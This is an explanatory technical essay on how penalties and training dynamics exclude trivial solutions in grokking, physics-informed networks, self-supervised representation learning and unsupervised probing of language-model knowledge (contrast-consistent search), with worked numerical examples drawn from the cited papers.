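Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a more general result that does not require large initial weights. As the weight decay strength λ approaches zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay and reaches the solution that the initial weights determine. After a time of about 1/λ, it begins to move along the set of solutions towards smaller weights. In linear regression, it moves from the solution nearest the initial weights to the minimum-norm solution.

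In a nonlinear network, this slide can end at a local minimum of the norm, so the initial weights may affect the result however long training lasts. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a well-behaved solution set, and it does not cover ReLU networks or classification with separable classes. In an experiment with a ReLU network, the fitted curve still changed late in training, from one that fit poorly between the data points to one with few kinks.

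Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking in regression without weight decay. The molecule experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to be such a case, because the network was trained to predict a number without weight decay, and its test loss still dropped sharply late in training. Finite steps or batch noise may have played the role of weight decay in that experiment.

### What determines the delay

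Later experiments confirm that stronger weight decay shortens the delay, but only within a range. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, λ. No network grokked at λ = 0.01 or below. Between 0.1 and 1, all of them did, and the average time fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100. Because a tenfold increase in λ produced only a sixfold drop, the relationship is only approximately inverse. At λ = 2 only three of the ten networks grokked, and at λ = 5 none did.

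The optimiser also affects the delay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found that the squared weight norm of small transformers trained with AdamW fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, but at about a quarter of the rate for plain SGD.

Large weights delay generalisation even when they are not shrinking, so the time they take to shrink is not the only cause of the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm fixed during training and found that the delay grew exponentially with the chosen norm.

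A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is also not evidence that the network has learned new features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features follow the same rule, as the linear example does. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives it for networks that learn features, because weight decay sets how fast those features develop. Researchers have to measure the features or the kernel directly to tell the two cases apart.

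The late solution can also be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network on 32 examples whose two classes were separated by a wide gap in Euclidean distance. The early solution, which maximises that gap, reached 100% test accuracy. Weight decay then moved the network towards a sparse solution, and test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. This example shows that the mechanisms that remove the influence of the initial weights do not always improve generalisation. Das and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms do both, which fits their image classifiers.

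## How do penalties keep equation-solving networks away from trivial solutions?

Weight decay favours small weights, but when a network has to solve an equation, the solution it favours may be useless. The zero function satisfies every linear equation with zero on its right-hand side, so a network that outputs zero everywhere has an equation loss of zero. Excluding this solution requires a further constraint, such as a boundary condition, an initial condition or an added penalty.

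### Why training ends at trivial solutions

Training can lower the loss just by shrinking an inaccurate answer. If the equation is linear with zero on the right-hand side, halving the network's output halves the residual and quarters the loss without improving the answer's shape.

The zero function is also easy to represent. A network with one input and 100 hidden neurons produces it whenever the 100 output weights and the output bias are zero, whatever the other 200 weights are. A network initialised with small weights starts close to it.

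Training can stop at a zero output even when zero is not a solution. In ordinary regression, if all the output weights are zero, the loss has zero slope with respect to every hidden weight. Its slopes with respect to the output weights also vanish if the product of each hidden neuron's output with the target averages to zero. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, found that Newton's method with exact second derivatives reliably ended at such points in regression and in two boundary value problems. Newton's method solves for any point where all the slopes vanish. These points were saddles, from which the loss still falls in some directions, so methods that only move downhill usually leave them.

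Initial conditions do not always keep a PINN from a trivial solution. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained one on the oscillator equation u″ = −u with u(0) = −2 and u′(0) = 0, whose only solution is −2 cos t. The network found this curve with 68 random collocation points. With 32, it followed the curve at first, then dropped to zero inside a wide gap between two points and stayed there. Zero satisfies the equation at every later point, and the switch does not add to the loss because no collocation point lies in the gap.

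The squared residual had a sharp spike near the switch, so Leiteritz and Pflüger added a penalty on its steepest slope at the collocation points. The network then succeeded with 32 points, and with only 12 when they also spaced the points evenly. This penalty adds no outside information, because an exact solution has zero residual everywhere, so the slope of its squared residual is also zero. But the penalty still applies at only finitely many points, so by Langer's argument false solutions with zero loss still exist, although training is less likely to reach them.

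Different seeds can produce different mixtures of true and false solutions. Haitsiukevich and Ilin (2022), in *Improved Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Model Ensembles*, trained the same network from two random starts on the convection equation, for which Andersen and Matsubara's network returned zero over most of the domain. Both trained networks were correct near the initial condition. Further away, each switched to a different wrong function that was simpler and nearly satisfied the equation.

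Haitsiukevich and Ilin use this disagreement to avoid false solutions. They train five networks, at first only on collocation points close to the known values, and add points further out once the networks agree nearby. The correct solution then spreads outwards before a false one can form.

### A family of sine waves

In these examples the full problem had one solution. Other problems have many, and the trivial solution is one of them. Take

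y″ + π²y = 0, with y(0) = y(1) = 0.

Every function A·sin(πx), including the zero function at A = 0, satisfies the equation and the boundary conditions exactly, so adding collocation points cannot determine A.

One remedy is to add the normalisation term (∫y² − 1)². For A·sin(πx) the integral is A²/2, so the term is zero at A = ±√2 and equals 1 at A = 0. If gradient flow changes only A, then

dA/dt = 2A − A³.

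A converges to √2 from any positive starting value and to −√2 from any negative one. The penalty term depends on y², so it fixes the size of the wave, while the initialisation determines its sign. If A starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and if it starts near zero, it changes slowly at first. Reaching A = 1.4 takes 2.3 units of time from 0.1 and 4.6 from 0.001.

The zero function is now a saddle point: near it, the loss falls along sin(πx) but rises along the waves that do not solve the equation. For example, adding B·sin(2πx) with small B lowers the normalisation term by about B² but raises the average squared residual by about 438B².

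A reciprocal barrier, 1/∫y², also excludes the zero solution, since it is infinite there. On the family it equals 2/A², which keeps falling as A grows. Gradient flow gives dA/dt = 4/A³, so A⁴ increases by 16 per unit of time without limit, and the final size depends on when training stops. From a small start, A is about 20 after 10,000 units of time and 63 after a million.

In practice, the wave's size also depends on the network's inaccuracy. Suppose the network's best approximation to the sine wave leaves an average squared residual of εA². The total loss εA² + 2/A² is lowest when A⁴ = 2/ε, so for ε = 10⁻⁶ training settles at A ≈ 38. A more accurate network would give a larger wave. With the normalisation term, the same inaccuracy changes A by less than one part in a million.

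In an eigenvalue problem, the network must find both a function f and a number λ, the eigenvalue. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Quantum Eigenvalue Problems* (Jin, Mattheakis and Protopapas, 2022) criticises an earlier method that added 1/f² and 1/λ² to the loss. Neither term can reach zero while f and λ are finite, so both introduce errors. For example, if π² is replaced by an unknown λ in the sine problem and the amplitude is held at √2, the 1/λ² term moves the best λ from 9.870 to 9.871.

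Jin and colleagues use a normalisation term instead. In quantum mechanics the integral of the squared function is a total probability and must equal 1, so the term imposes a condition the physics already requires. It does not determine the function's sign, which has no physical meaning.

### Four kinds of penalty

Penalties against trivial solutions fall into four broad kinds. The table shows each one applied to the sine problem, where training has already found one solution, y₁ = √2·sin(πx).

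| Kind | Example | Effect on A | What it adds to the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation target | (∫y² − 1)² | √2 or −√2 | A size |
| Barrier | 1/∫y² | Grows without limit | A preference for large solutions |
| Known value | (y(½) − 1)² | 1 | A size and a sign |
| Repulsion | exp(−∫(y − y₁)²) | Moves away from √2 | A preference for something new |

Penalising the network for missing a known value of the solution gives the most definite answer, but it only works when such a value is available. Physicists also use a known value to constrain their reconstructions of correlators, which describe how quantities at different points are related. A penalty that pushes the network away from y₁ does not exclude the zero function, so it usually needs to be combined with another penalty. Trivial solutions are also a risk outside equation solving, because networks that learn without labels can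 minimise their loss with a constant output.

Repulsion is useful when a problem has several genuine solutions. If λ is free in the sine problem, every wave sin(nπx) is a solution, with λ = n²π². Jin and colleagues find such solutions one after another by adding to the loss the inner product of the current function with the sum of those already found. The inner product of two functions is the integral of their product, and it is zero for any two different waves here. The paper prints the term without a square, which would give −y₁ a lower loss than a new wave; squaring the term fixes this. They found the four lowest states of a particle in a finite well using the inner-product term and a network restricted to symmetric or antisymmetric functions.

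### Two phases for one measurement

In particle scattering, experiments measure the size of a complex amplitude at each angle but not its phase φ. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the phase has to satisfy an integral equation. If φ solves it, so does π − φ, which physicists regard as a trivial copy. In 1966 Crichton found a case with two solutions that are not copies of each other.

Dersy, Schwartz and Zhiboedov (2023), in *Reconstructing S-matrix Phases with Machine Learning*, first tried to recover both of Crichton's phases by training two networks from different random initialisations. The networks found φ and π − φ, which are trivially equivalent, so the second run gave no new solution. Other initialisations could reach Crichton's second phase, but only by chance.

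They then trained two networks together with a repulsion term that grows when one phase approaches either the other phase or its trivial copy. One version of the term acted only from epoch 200 to 300 of 10,000, and another acted from the beginning and faded. Both versions recovered Crichton's two phases. The repulsion has to end because it is never exactly zero and would otherwise distort the solutions. After it ends, only the integral equation determines whether each phase is correct.

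Dersy and colleagues also let the networks vary the measured sizes to look for new ambiguous cases. Physicists rank such cases by a number called sin μ, and have proved that the phase is unique, apart from the trivial copy, when sin μ is below 0.86. The lowest published value for an ambiguous case had been about 2.15. Dersy and colleagues found a case at about 1.67 by combining the networks with a conventional high-precision method.

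### Searching for solvable spin chains

The Yang–Baxter equation identifies chains of quantum spins that physicists can solve exactly, which they call integrable. The unknown is a matrix R(u) that acts on two spins and depends on a number u:

R₁₂(u − v)R₁₃(u)R₂₃(v) = R₂₃(v)R₁₃(u)R₁₂(u − v).

The subscripts show which two of three spins each matrix acts on. At u = 0, R must equal P, the matrix that swaps two spins. The slope of R at u = 0, multiplied by P, gives the Hamiltonian H, which describes the energy of neighbouring spins.

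The trivial solution is R(u) = P for every u. It satisfies the equation and the condition at u = 0, but its Hamiltonian is zero, so the spins do not interact. Lal, Majumder and Sobko (2023), in *The R-mAtrIx Net*, tried writing R(u) as P plus a learned correction that is fixed at zero when u = 0. This guaranteed the condition at u = 0 but started training close to the trivial solution, and the correction almost always collapsed to zero everywhere.

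The main method instead uses separate networks for the entries of R. It penalises any departure of R from P at u = 0 and, in most runs, any departure of the Hamiltonian from a chosen one. Choosing a nonzero Hamiltonian excludes the trivial solution. The method recovered all 14 known classes of chains with two-state spins, with errors of about 0.01% to 0.1%.

A chosen Hamiltonian can also conflict with the Yang–Baxter equation. When Lal and colleagues supplied one that is not integrable, the Yang–Baxter loss levelled off about ten times higher than with an integrable one. Checking only the average loss can miss such a conflict, because R(u) can match the chosen Hamiltonian at u = 0 and then change quickly into a solution with a different Hamiltonian. The error is then large only near zero, much as the oscillator's switch was hidden between collocation points.

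To find new Hamiltonians, Lal and colleagues saved two solutions and used the penalty term exp(−‖H − H₀‖/σ) to repel the network from each saved Hamiltonian H₀. Each search trained for one epoch with this term and then for five without it. Fifty searches gave 50 integrable Hamiltonians, which fell into the two families known to exist in that setting. The test was not blind, because they began where the two families meet and made sure that they had one starting solution from each.

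Two years later, the same group searched for solutions for spins with three or four states, where no complete list exists. In *Deep Learning based discovery of Integrable Systems*, Lal, Majumder and Sobko (2025) require the average absolute value of the entries of H to be 1. This excludes H = 0 but loses little else, because the Yang–Baxter equation does not fix the overall size of H. Replacing u with cu multiplies H by c and leaves the equation satisfied.

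A variant sets separate random targets for the diagonal and off-diagonal entries. This is a stronger assumption because it excludes purely diagonal Hamiltonians. One of the 14 known classes for two-state spins is diagonal. Another term keeps training away from a whole family of solutions. It uses polynomials that are zero on that family and requires their combined size to be 1. Unlike the exponential repulsion, this term can reach zero.

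Training cuts the weight of these penalties tenfold after 20,000 of 50,000 steps. A separate calculation then refines each numerical Hamiltonian without the penalties and looks for exact relations between its entries. The search produced several hundred new families. All satisfy an algebraic condition that is necessary for integrability and that physicists conjecture is also sufficient, though Lal and colleagues derived the full matrix R for only a few. Because the exact formulas satisfy this condition without the penalties, the penalties affected which families the search found but not whether they are valid.

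### Metrics that shrink to nothing

A metric is a function that gives the distance between neighbouring points of a curved space. An Einstein metric g satisfies Ric(g) = λg, where the Ricci tensor Ric(g) is an average of the curvature and λ is a constant. In *AInstein*, Hirst, Schettini Gherardini and Stapleton (2025) trained networks to find such metrics on spheres of two to five dimensions. Two overlapping maps cover each sphere, and the loss penalises errors in the equation and disagreement between the maps.

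The error in the equation and the disagreement between the maps can both go to zero without the network finding a solution. Suppose the metric on each map is a constant c times the identity matrix. Its Ricci tensor is zero, so the error in the equation is proportional to c. The disagreement between the maps is also proportional to c, so the loss goes to zero as c does. Hirst and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their networks, where the metric and its Ricci tensor shrank together.

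One such penalty, a finiteness term, is low when the sum of the absolute values of the metric's components falls within a chosen range, and rises on either side. It normalises the metric to a range instead of a single value. If λ = 0, any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so the range only sets the scale. If λ = 1, the equation fixes the size, so a badly chosen range could exclude the true solution.

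The networks started from the flat identity metric, because a random start was too rough and made the loss very large. On a sphere, this flat metric could not itself become a trivial solution, because no flat metric can agree across both coordinate maps. Nobody knows whether spheres of four or five dimensions have a metric with zero Ricci tensor, but Hirst and colleagues report numerical evidence that they do not. That evidence depends on the finiteness term, because without it a shrinking metric would have looked like a solution.

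### Black holes and the flat solution

In July 2026 the same group applied the method to spacetime. In *Black Hole Black Boxes*, Hirst, Schettini Gherardini and Stapleton (2026) look for metrics with zero Ricci tensor, which solve Einstein's equation for empty space. Each point of their spacetime has a time coordinate, a radial coordinate and a position on a sphere.

Training is now at real risk of converging to flat spacetime, a trivial solution, because empty space without a black hole solves the equation. The network's output starts near the flat metric of a five-dimensional space that contains the spacetime. This flat metric solves the vacuum equation in five dimensions, but when restricted to the four-dimensional spacetime it has the curvature of a sphere of fixed radius. The starting metric is therefore close to a simple one but does not solve the equation. The spacetime becomes exactly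 flat if the sphere's radius varies in the right way.

The first target was the Schwarzschild metric, which describes a non-rotating black hole of mass m. One penalty enforces spherical symmetry. By the Birkhoff–Jebsen theorem, every spherically symmetric solution is locally a Schwarzschild metric with some mass. The mass corresponds to A in the sine problem, and m = 0 gives flat spacetime.

The Weyl term excludes m = 0. The Weyl tensor is the part of the curvature that can remain when the Ricci tensor is zero, and I is a number built from its square. For a Schwarzschild black hole, r³√|I| = √3·m at every radius r, so the term is the average of

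(r³√|I| − √3·m)².

With m = 1, flat spacetime has I = 0 and a penalty of 3 at every point. The penalty term takes r from the exact Schwarzschild solution, so it prescribes the curvature at each point and not just a size.

A determinant term prevents a different collapse, in which the time and radial part of the metric degenerates. The term is the average of 1/|det|, where det is the determinant of that part. This reciprocal barrier always favours a larger |det|.

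The networks from all ten seeds closely matched the Schwarzschild metric. Their average error in Einstein's equation was about 200 times lower than that of networks trained to copy the exact metric, probably because computing the Ricci tensor requires second derivatives, which amplify small copying errors. Hirst and colleagues also checked the total squared curvature K and obtained 47.90 for Kr⁶/m², which should be 48. The Weyl term had already set this value, because K is 16 times I in empty space, so the check is not independent confirmation, although they describe it that way.

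### How the target profile shapes the metric

A second search looked for metrics unlike Schwarzschild. It used the speciality index S, a number computed from the Weyl tensor that equals 1 for both Schwarzschild and rotating black holes. Metrics with other values belong to a broader class called Petrov type I. The search replaced the symmetry and Weyl terms with a penalty on the difference between S and a target profile that varies around 2.

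The ten runs gave an average S of 1.994. This number reflects the profile Hirst and colleagues imposed, which they chose arbitrarily, and they expect that any other complex value would work equally well. The finding, if it holds up, is that metrics with this profile can come close to solving Einstein's equation.

The paper also describes a curvature repeller, a penalty proportional to 1/(|K| + ε) that discourages flat metrics. It reports using the repeller in the search, but the published settings give it a weight of zero. The profile term may have been enough without it, because the formula used for S returns 0 in flat spacetime, and the profile term penalises that value by about 4 when the target is 2.

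Nothing in this search fixes the overall scale except the determinant term. Multiplying the metric by a constant leaves the other two terms unchanged, because the equation loss now divides by |I|, but it lowers the determinant term. The sine problem suggests that the metric should grow, and the reported sizes fit that prediction:

| Search | Average S | Average size of metric components | Leftover Ricci curvature |
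|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild | 0.9999 | 4.3 | about 1% |
| Type I | 1.994 | 49 | about 2% |
| Type I black hole | 1.99 | 1.8 | about 6% |

The last column roughly estimates the share of the total curvature that is Ricci curvature, using the reported losses and the relation between K and I. This share would be zero for an exact solution.

The third search added two terms to turn the type I metrics into black holes. A horizon anchor fixes the scale by applying the Weyl term only near r = 2m, the horizon of a Schwarzschild black hole. A trapped-surface term applies inside r = 2m. It requires the surfaces formed by light sent inwards and outwards from a sphere either to both shrink, as inside a black hole, or to both grow, as inside a white hole (a time-reversed black hole).

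In 20 runs, 97% to 99% of the sampled interior points met this condition. About half the seeds gave black holes and half gave white holes. The penalty is the same when time runs backwards, just as (∫y² − 1)² is the same for y and −y, so the random initialisation determines the direction of time.

The penalties specified the position of the horizon, the curvature there and the value of S. The network found a metric that nearly satisfies these conditions and Einstein's equation together. It is still unclear whether an exact solution lies nearby. Israel proved that a static black hole in empty space with a regular horizon must be Schwarzschild if spacetime becomes flat far away. The loss does not require the metric to be static or to become flat far away, so an exact type I solution could exist without contradicting the theorem, but it would not be a static, isolated black hole.

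## How do networks trained without labels avoid a constant answer?

Training on unlabelled images also has a trivial solution. A common method makes two views of each image, such as two random crops with altered colours, and trains an encoder to give both views the same list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding that stays the same after cropping and recolouring should describe what is in the picture. But an encoder can also match the two views perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, which researchers call representation collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary along only a few directions.

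### Penalising a lack of variety

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, exclude collapse with two penalty terms. Let Z and Z′ be the embeddings of the two views for a batch of n images, with d numbers in each embedding. The loss is

25·s + 25·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′),

where the three terms are:

- Invariance: s = (1/n) Σ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖², the average squared distance between the two views of an image.
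- Variance: v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + 0.0001)), where Varⱼ is the variance of the j-th number across the batch.
- Covariance: c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cⱼₖ² over all j ≠ k, where Cⱼₖ is the covariance between the j-th and k-th numbers.

Take four images with two numbers in each embedding, and suppose the two views always agree, so that s = 0.

| Embeddings of the four images | Variance part | Covariance part | Loss |
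|---|---|---|---|
| All at (0, 0) | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Two at (1, 1), two at (−1, −1) | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| One at each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any other constant output also gives a loss of 49.5. In the second row, the embeddings lie on a line. This is called dimensional collapse, and only the covariance term penalises it.

The variance term uses a standard deviation because the slope of the variance shrinks as the embeddings get closer together. If they lie 0.01 from their mean, the slope with respect to that distance is 0.02 for the variance and 0.71 for the square root in the formula. Both slopes are zero at a perfectly constant output, so training would stay there, as it does in the sine problem at A = 0. However, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the constant output is not a global minimum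 under this kind of penalty.

All 24 arrangements in the last row have zero loss, as does any rotation of them, so the penalty does not determine which image goes to which corner.

Bardes and colleagues tested their encoder by training a linear classifier on its output for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy averaged 73.2% over three random initialisations and varied by less than 0.1 points. The three encoders were therefore about equally useful for this task, but their outputs could still differ, for example by a rotation, which a linear classifier can undo.

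VICReg penalises the output of an extra network that is discarded after training. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) finds that the part that is kept can still suffer dimensional collapse, and penalises that part directly. For a two-layer linear network, the paper proves that this penalty controls the relative size of the two layers' weights, much as the layer imbalance δ does, and that this prevents collapse.

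### Avoiding collapse without a penalty

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which avoids collapse without a penalty. SimSiam passes one view through the encoder and then through a small predictor network, and trains the result to point in the same direction as the embedding of the other view. It treats that other embedding as a fixed target when computing the gradient, which is called a stop-gradient.

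SimSiam's stop-gradient changes the training steps but not the loss function. A constant embedding still reaches the lowest possible loss, −1, so SimSiam avoids collapse through an implicit bias.

After 100 epochs on ImageNet, a linear classifier on SimSiam's encoder reached 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1, the outputs became constant and accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Training also collapsed without the predictor. In that case, the gradients from the two halves of the loss, one for each view, add up to half the gradient without a stop-gradient, so the stop-gradient doesn't change the direction. Removing batch normalisation from the final layers and the predictor cut accuracy to 34.6% but did not cause collapse.

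Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between estimating a target for each image and fitting the network to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead argues that part of the gradient prevents collapse by pushing embeddings away from their common average. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) gives a more general account for a linear model, in which seven ways of preventing collapse all work by changing the ratio of a force that makes the embeddings grow to one that makes them shrink. The network learns if this ratio is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1.

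### Matching a whole distribution

VICReg measures only the variances and covariances of the embeddings, which can be the same for very different distributions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives the example of an X-shaped cloud whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and each normally distributed. The paper proves that matching any finite number of moments, such as variances and covariances, does not determine the distribution.

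Their penalty, SIGReg, instead pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution in every direction. They chose this target because nobody knows in advance what the encoder will be used for, and an uneven spread makes the worst case worse for a linear classifier. SIGReg projects the batch onto random directions. For each direction it computes φ(t), the average of e^(itx) over the projected values x, which would be e^(−t²/2) for a standard normal distribution. The penalty is the average over directions of

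n ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² e^(−t²/2) dt.

With this penalty, a large image network reached 79% on ImageNet without a stop-gradient.

For the three batches in the table, averaging over all directions gives 1.64 for the constant output, 1.13 for the line and 0.19 for the four corners. Four random draws from the target distribution score 1.06 on average, so in a batch this small the line scores almost as well as a genuine sample. Larger batches help because, when the same patterns are repeated over more images, their scores grow in proportion to n, while the average for genuine samples stays at 1.06.

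The problem persists at realistic sizes. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 embeddings of 64 numbers each, confined them to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed as standard normal, as did 90% of those confined to 32. More random directions did not help, but SIGReg detected the collapse to 48 dimensions in batches of 1,024.

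Das and Chaudhari also argue that the target itself is wrong. In a standard normal distribution, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But if the views of image i all have length ρᵢ and their directions disagree by Dᵢ, the invariance term is proportional to Σρᵢ²Dᵢ. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The sum is 8 if the image with more disagreement gets the shorter length, and 17 if it gets the longer one. The invariance term therefore ties length to direction, which conflicts with the penalty.

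PolarReg, a replacement for SIGReg, separately matches the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them, and does not require independence. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9%, while an early version of PolarReg reached 81.0% without an added independence term and 80.0% with one.

### Which of the remaining solutions does training select?

Once a penalty has excluded the constant output, the invariance term ranks the remaining solutions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse this ranking for images generated from hidden variables (latents) such as position and colour. In their model, each latent z is standard normal, and the second view has the latent z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η, where η is independent noise.

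If an output h has mean 0 and variance 1, its invariance loss is 2 minus twice the correlation between h(z) and h(z′). For ρ = 0.9, three possible outputs compare as follows:

- h = z has correlation 0.9 and loss 0.20.
- h = (z² − 1)/√2 has correlation 0.9² = 0.81 and loss 0.38.
- h = (z³ − 3z)/√6 has correlation 0.9³ = 0.729 and loss 0.54.

Each added degree of nonlinearity multiplies the correlation by ρ, so a linear function of the latents is best. When there are as many outputs as latents, the optimum is a rotation or reflection of the true latents, no matter how complicated the process that turned them into images. The proof requires only that the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it also covers penalties on variance and covariance.

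In simulations, both SIGReg and VICReg recovered up to 2,048 latents almost perfectly, with a linear fit explaining over 99.9% of their variance. At 4,096 latents, the variance explained fell to 66% for SIGReg with batches of 256, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored it.

Klindt and colleagues prove that when latents are independent and change by additive noise, only a normal distribution gives this guarantee. For images of a two-jointed robot arm, a linear fit explained 95% of the variance when they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, but no more than 50% when the angles came from the arm's actual movements. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that the normal distribution's uniqueness does not always hold for latents such as angles and directions, and recommends a target that matches their geometry.

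Even under ideal conditions, the loss does not fix the rotation of the embedding, so one output may be position plus colour and another position minus colour. The initialisation can influence which mixture appears. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each latent separately, and *SplitJEPA* (2026) uses more varied pairs of views to separate latents that stay the same from latents that change. The prediction loss alone leaves even more freedom. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that, at zero error, a matching change to the predictor can cancel any invertible linear change to the embedding, including a stretch.

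The most predictable feature may also be the wrong one to learn. In video, an encoder could encode only the background, which stays constant within each recording. The embeddings of successive frames would then match perfectly, while those of different recordings would vary enough to satisfy the penalty. *H-JEPA* (2026) calls this slow-feature collapse and argues that the loss can favour it, because the moving parts of a scene are never fully predictable. To counter this, it adds a loss term that trains the network to infer the agent's actions from the embeddings.

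### Searching a language model for truth

Methods for extracting a language model's knowledge can also exclude a trivial answer without finding the wanted one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches without labels for a direction inside the model that separates true statements from false ones.

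CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations, the numbers in one of its hidden layers, for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself is less prominent. Finally, it trains a probe, a linear function squashed to lie between 0 and 1, to output the probability that each text is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", the loss for one question is

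[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, requires one of them to be close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss had only the consistency term, a probe could reach zero by outputting 0.5 for every input; with only the confidence term, it could do so by always outputting 0. With both terms, the best constant output is 0.4, which still has a loss of 0.20. The last two rows show opposite answers with the same loss, so the CCS loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the more accurate of the two labellings.

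Burns et al. trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrong answers before the questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

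### Many features besides truth have zero loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the two terms. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both. If h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, then setting p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) makes both terms zero. For ten questions, all 1,024 possible sets of answers have zero loss.

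A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the pair (0.9, 0.2) with (0.1, 0.8) reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term scores values near 0 and near 1 alike. We can do this for any subset of the questions, so any probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers with the same loss.

Like Langer's theorems, these results show that unwanted solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe can express only some of these solutions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns with 50 random seeds, which changed only the probe's starting weights. Most of their main results are for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

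In one test, the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probe's accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. For many seeds, but not all, it instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. A direction that marked only the added word would fail the consistency term, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. The probes that separated the two words must therefore have used a feature that combines the word with the proposed answer.

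They then replaced the random word with a stated opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the split between seeds disappeared. In a subtler test, they added to the prompt that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. With almost half the seeds, the probe gave Alice's answer on company questions, and with the rest it was mostly correct. The initialisation mattered when the two features were similarly prominent, but not when one was much more prominent.

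The results have limits. Another model, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, was harder to mislead, and Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the opinion and the proposed answer use the same word, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

Their comparison of CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) suggests that much of CCS's success comes from the paired texts and from truth being prominent in the chosen datasets, rather than from the loss. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it ignores consistency. Yet its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict.

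### Replies and later tests

One defence is that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups.

Other replies change the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. This can remove a distraction such as "Banana", but the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) redefines consistency in relative terms, which turns the search into a standard matrix problem that can be solved directly, without a random start. However, the paper confirms that models encode truth together with polarity (whether a sentence is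 affirmative or negated). CCS is still used, for example as the basis of new measures in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

The broadest test so far supports the objection. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared CCS with PCA, prompting, combinations of many probes, and probes trained on easy questions with known answers. They used Llama 3.1 models from 2024. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a character's opinion about the solution. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

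Another test used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the question was about accuracy, every method except combinations of PCA probes matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. No method was reliable across all the tests, and a user without labels would have no direct way to notice the failure.

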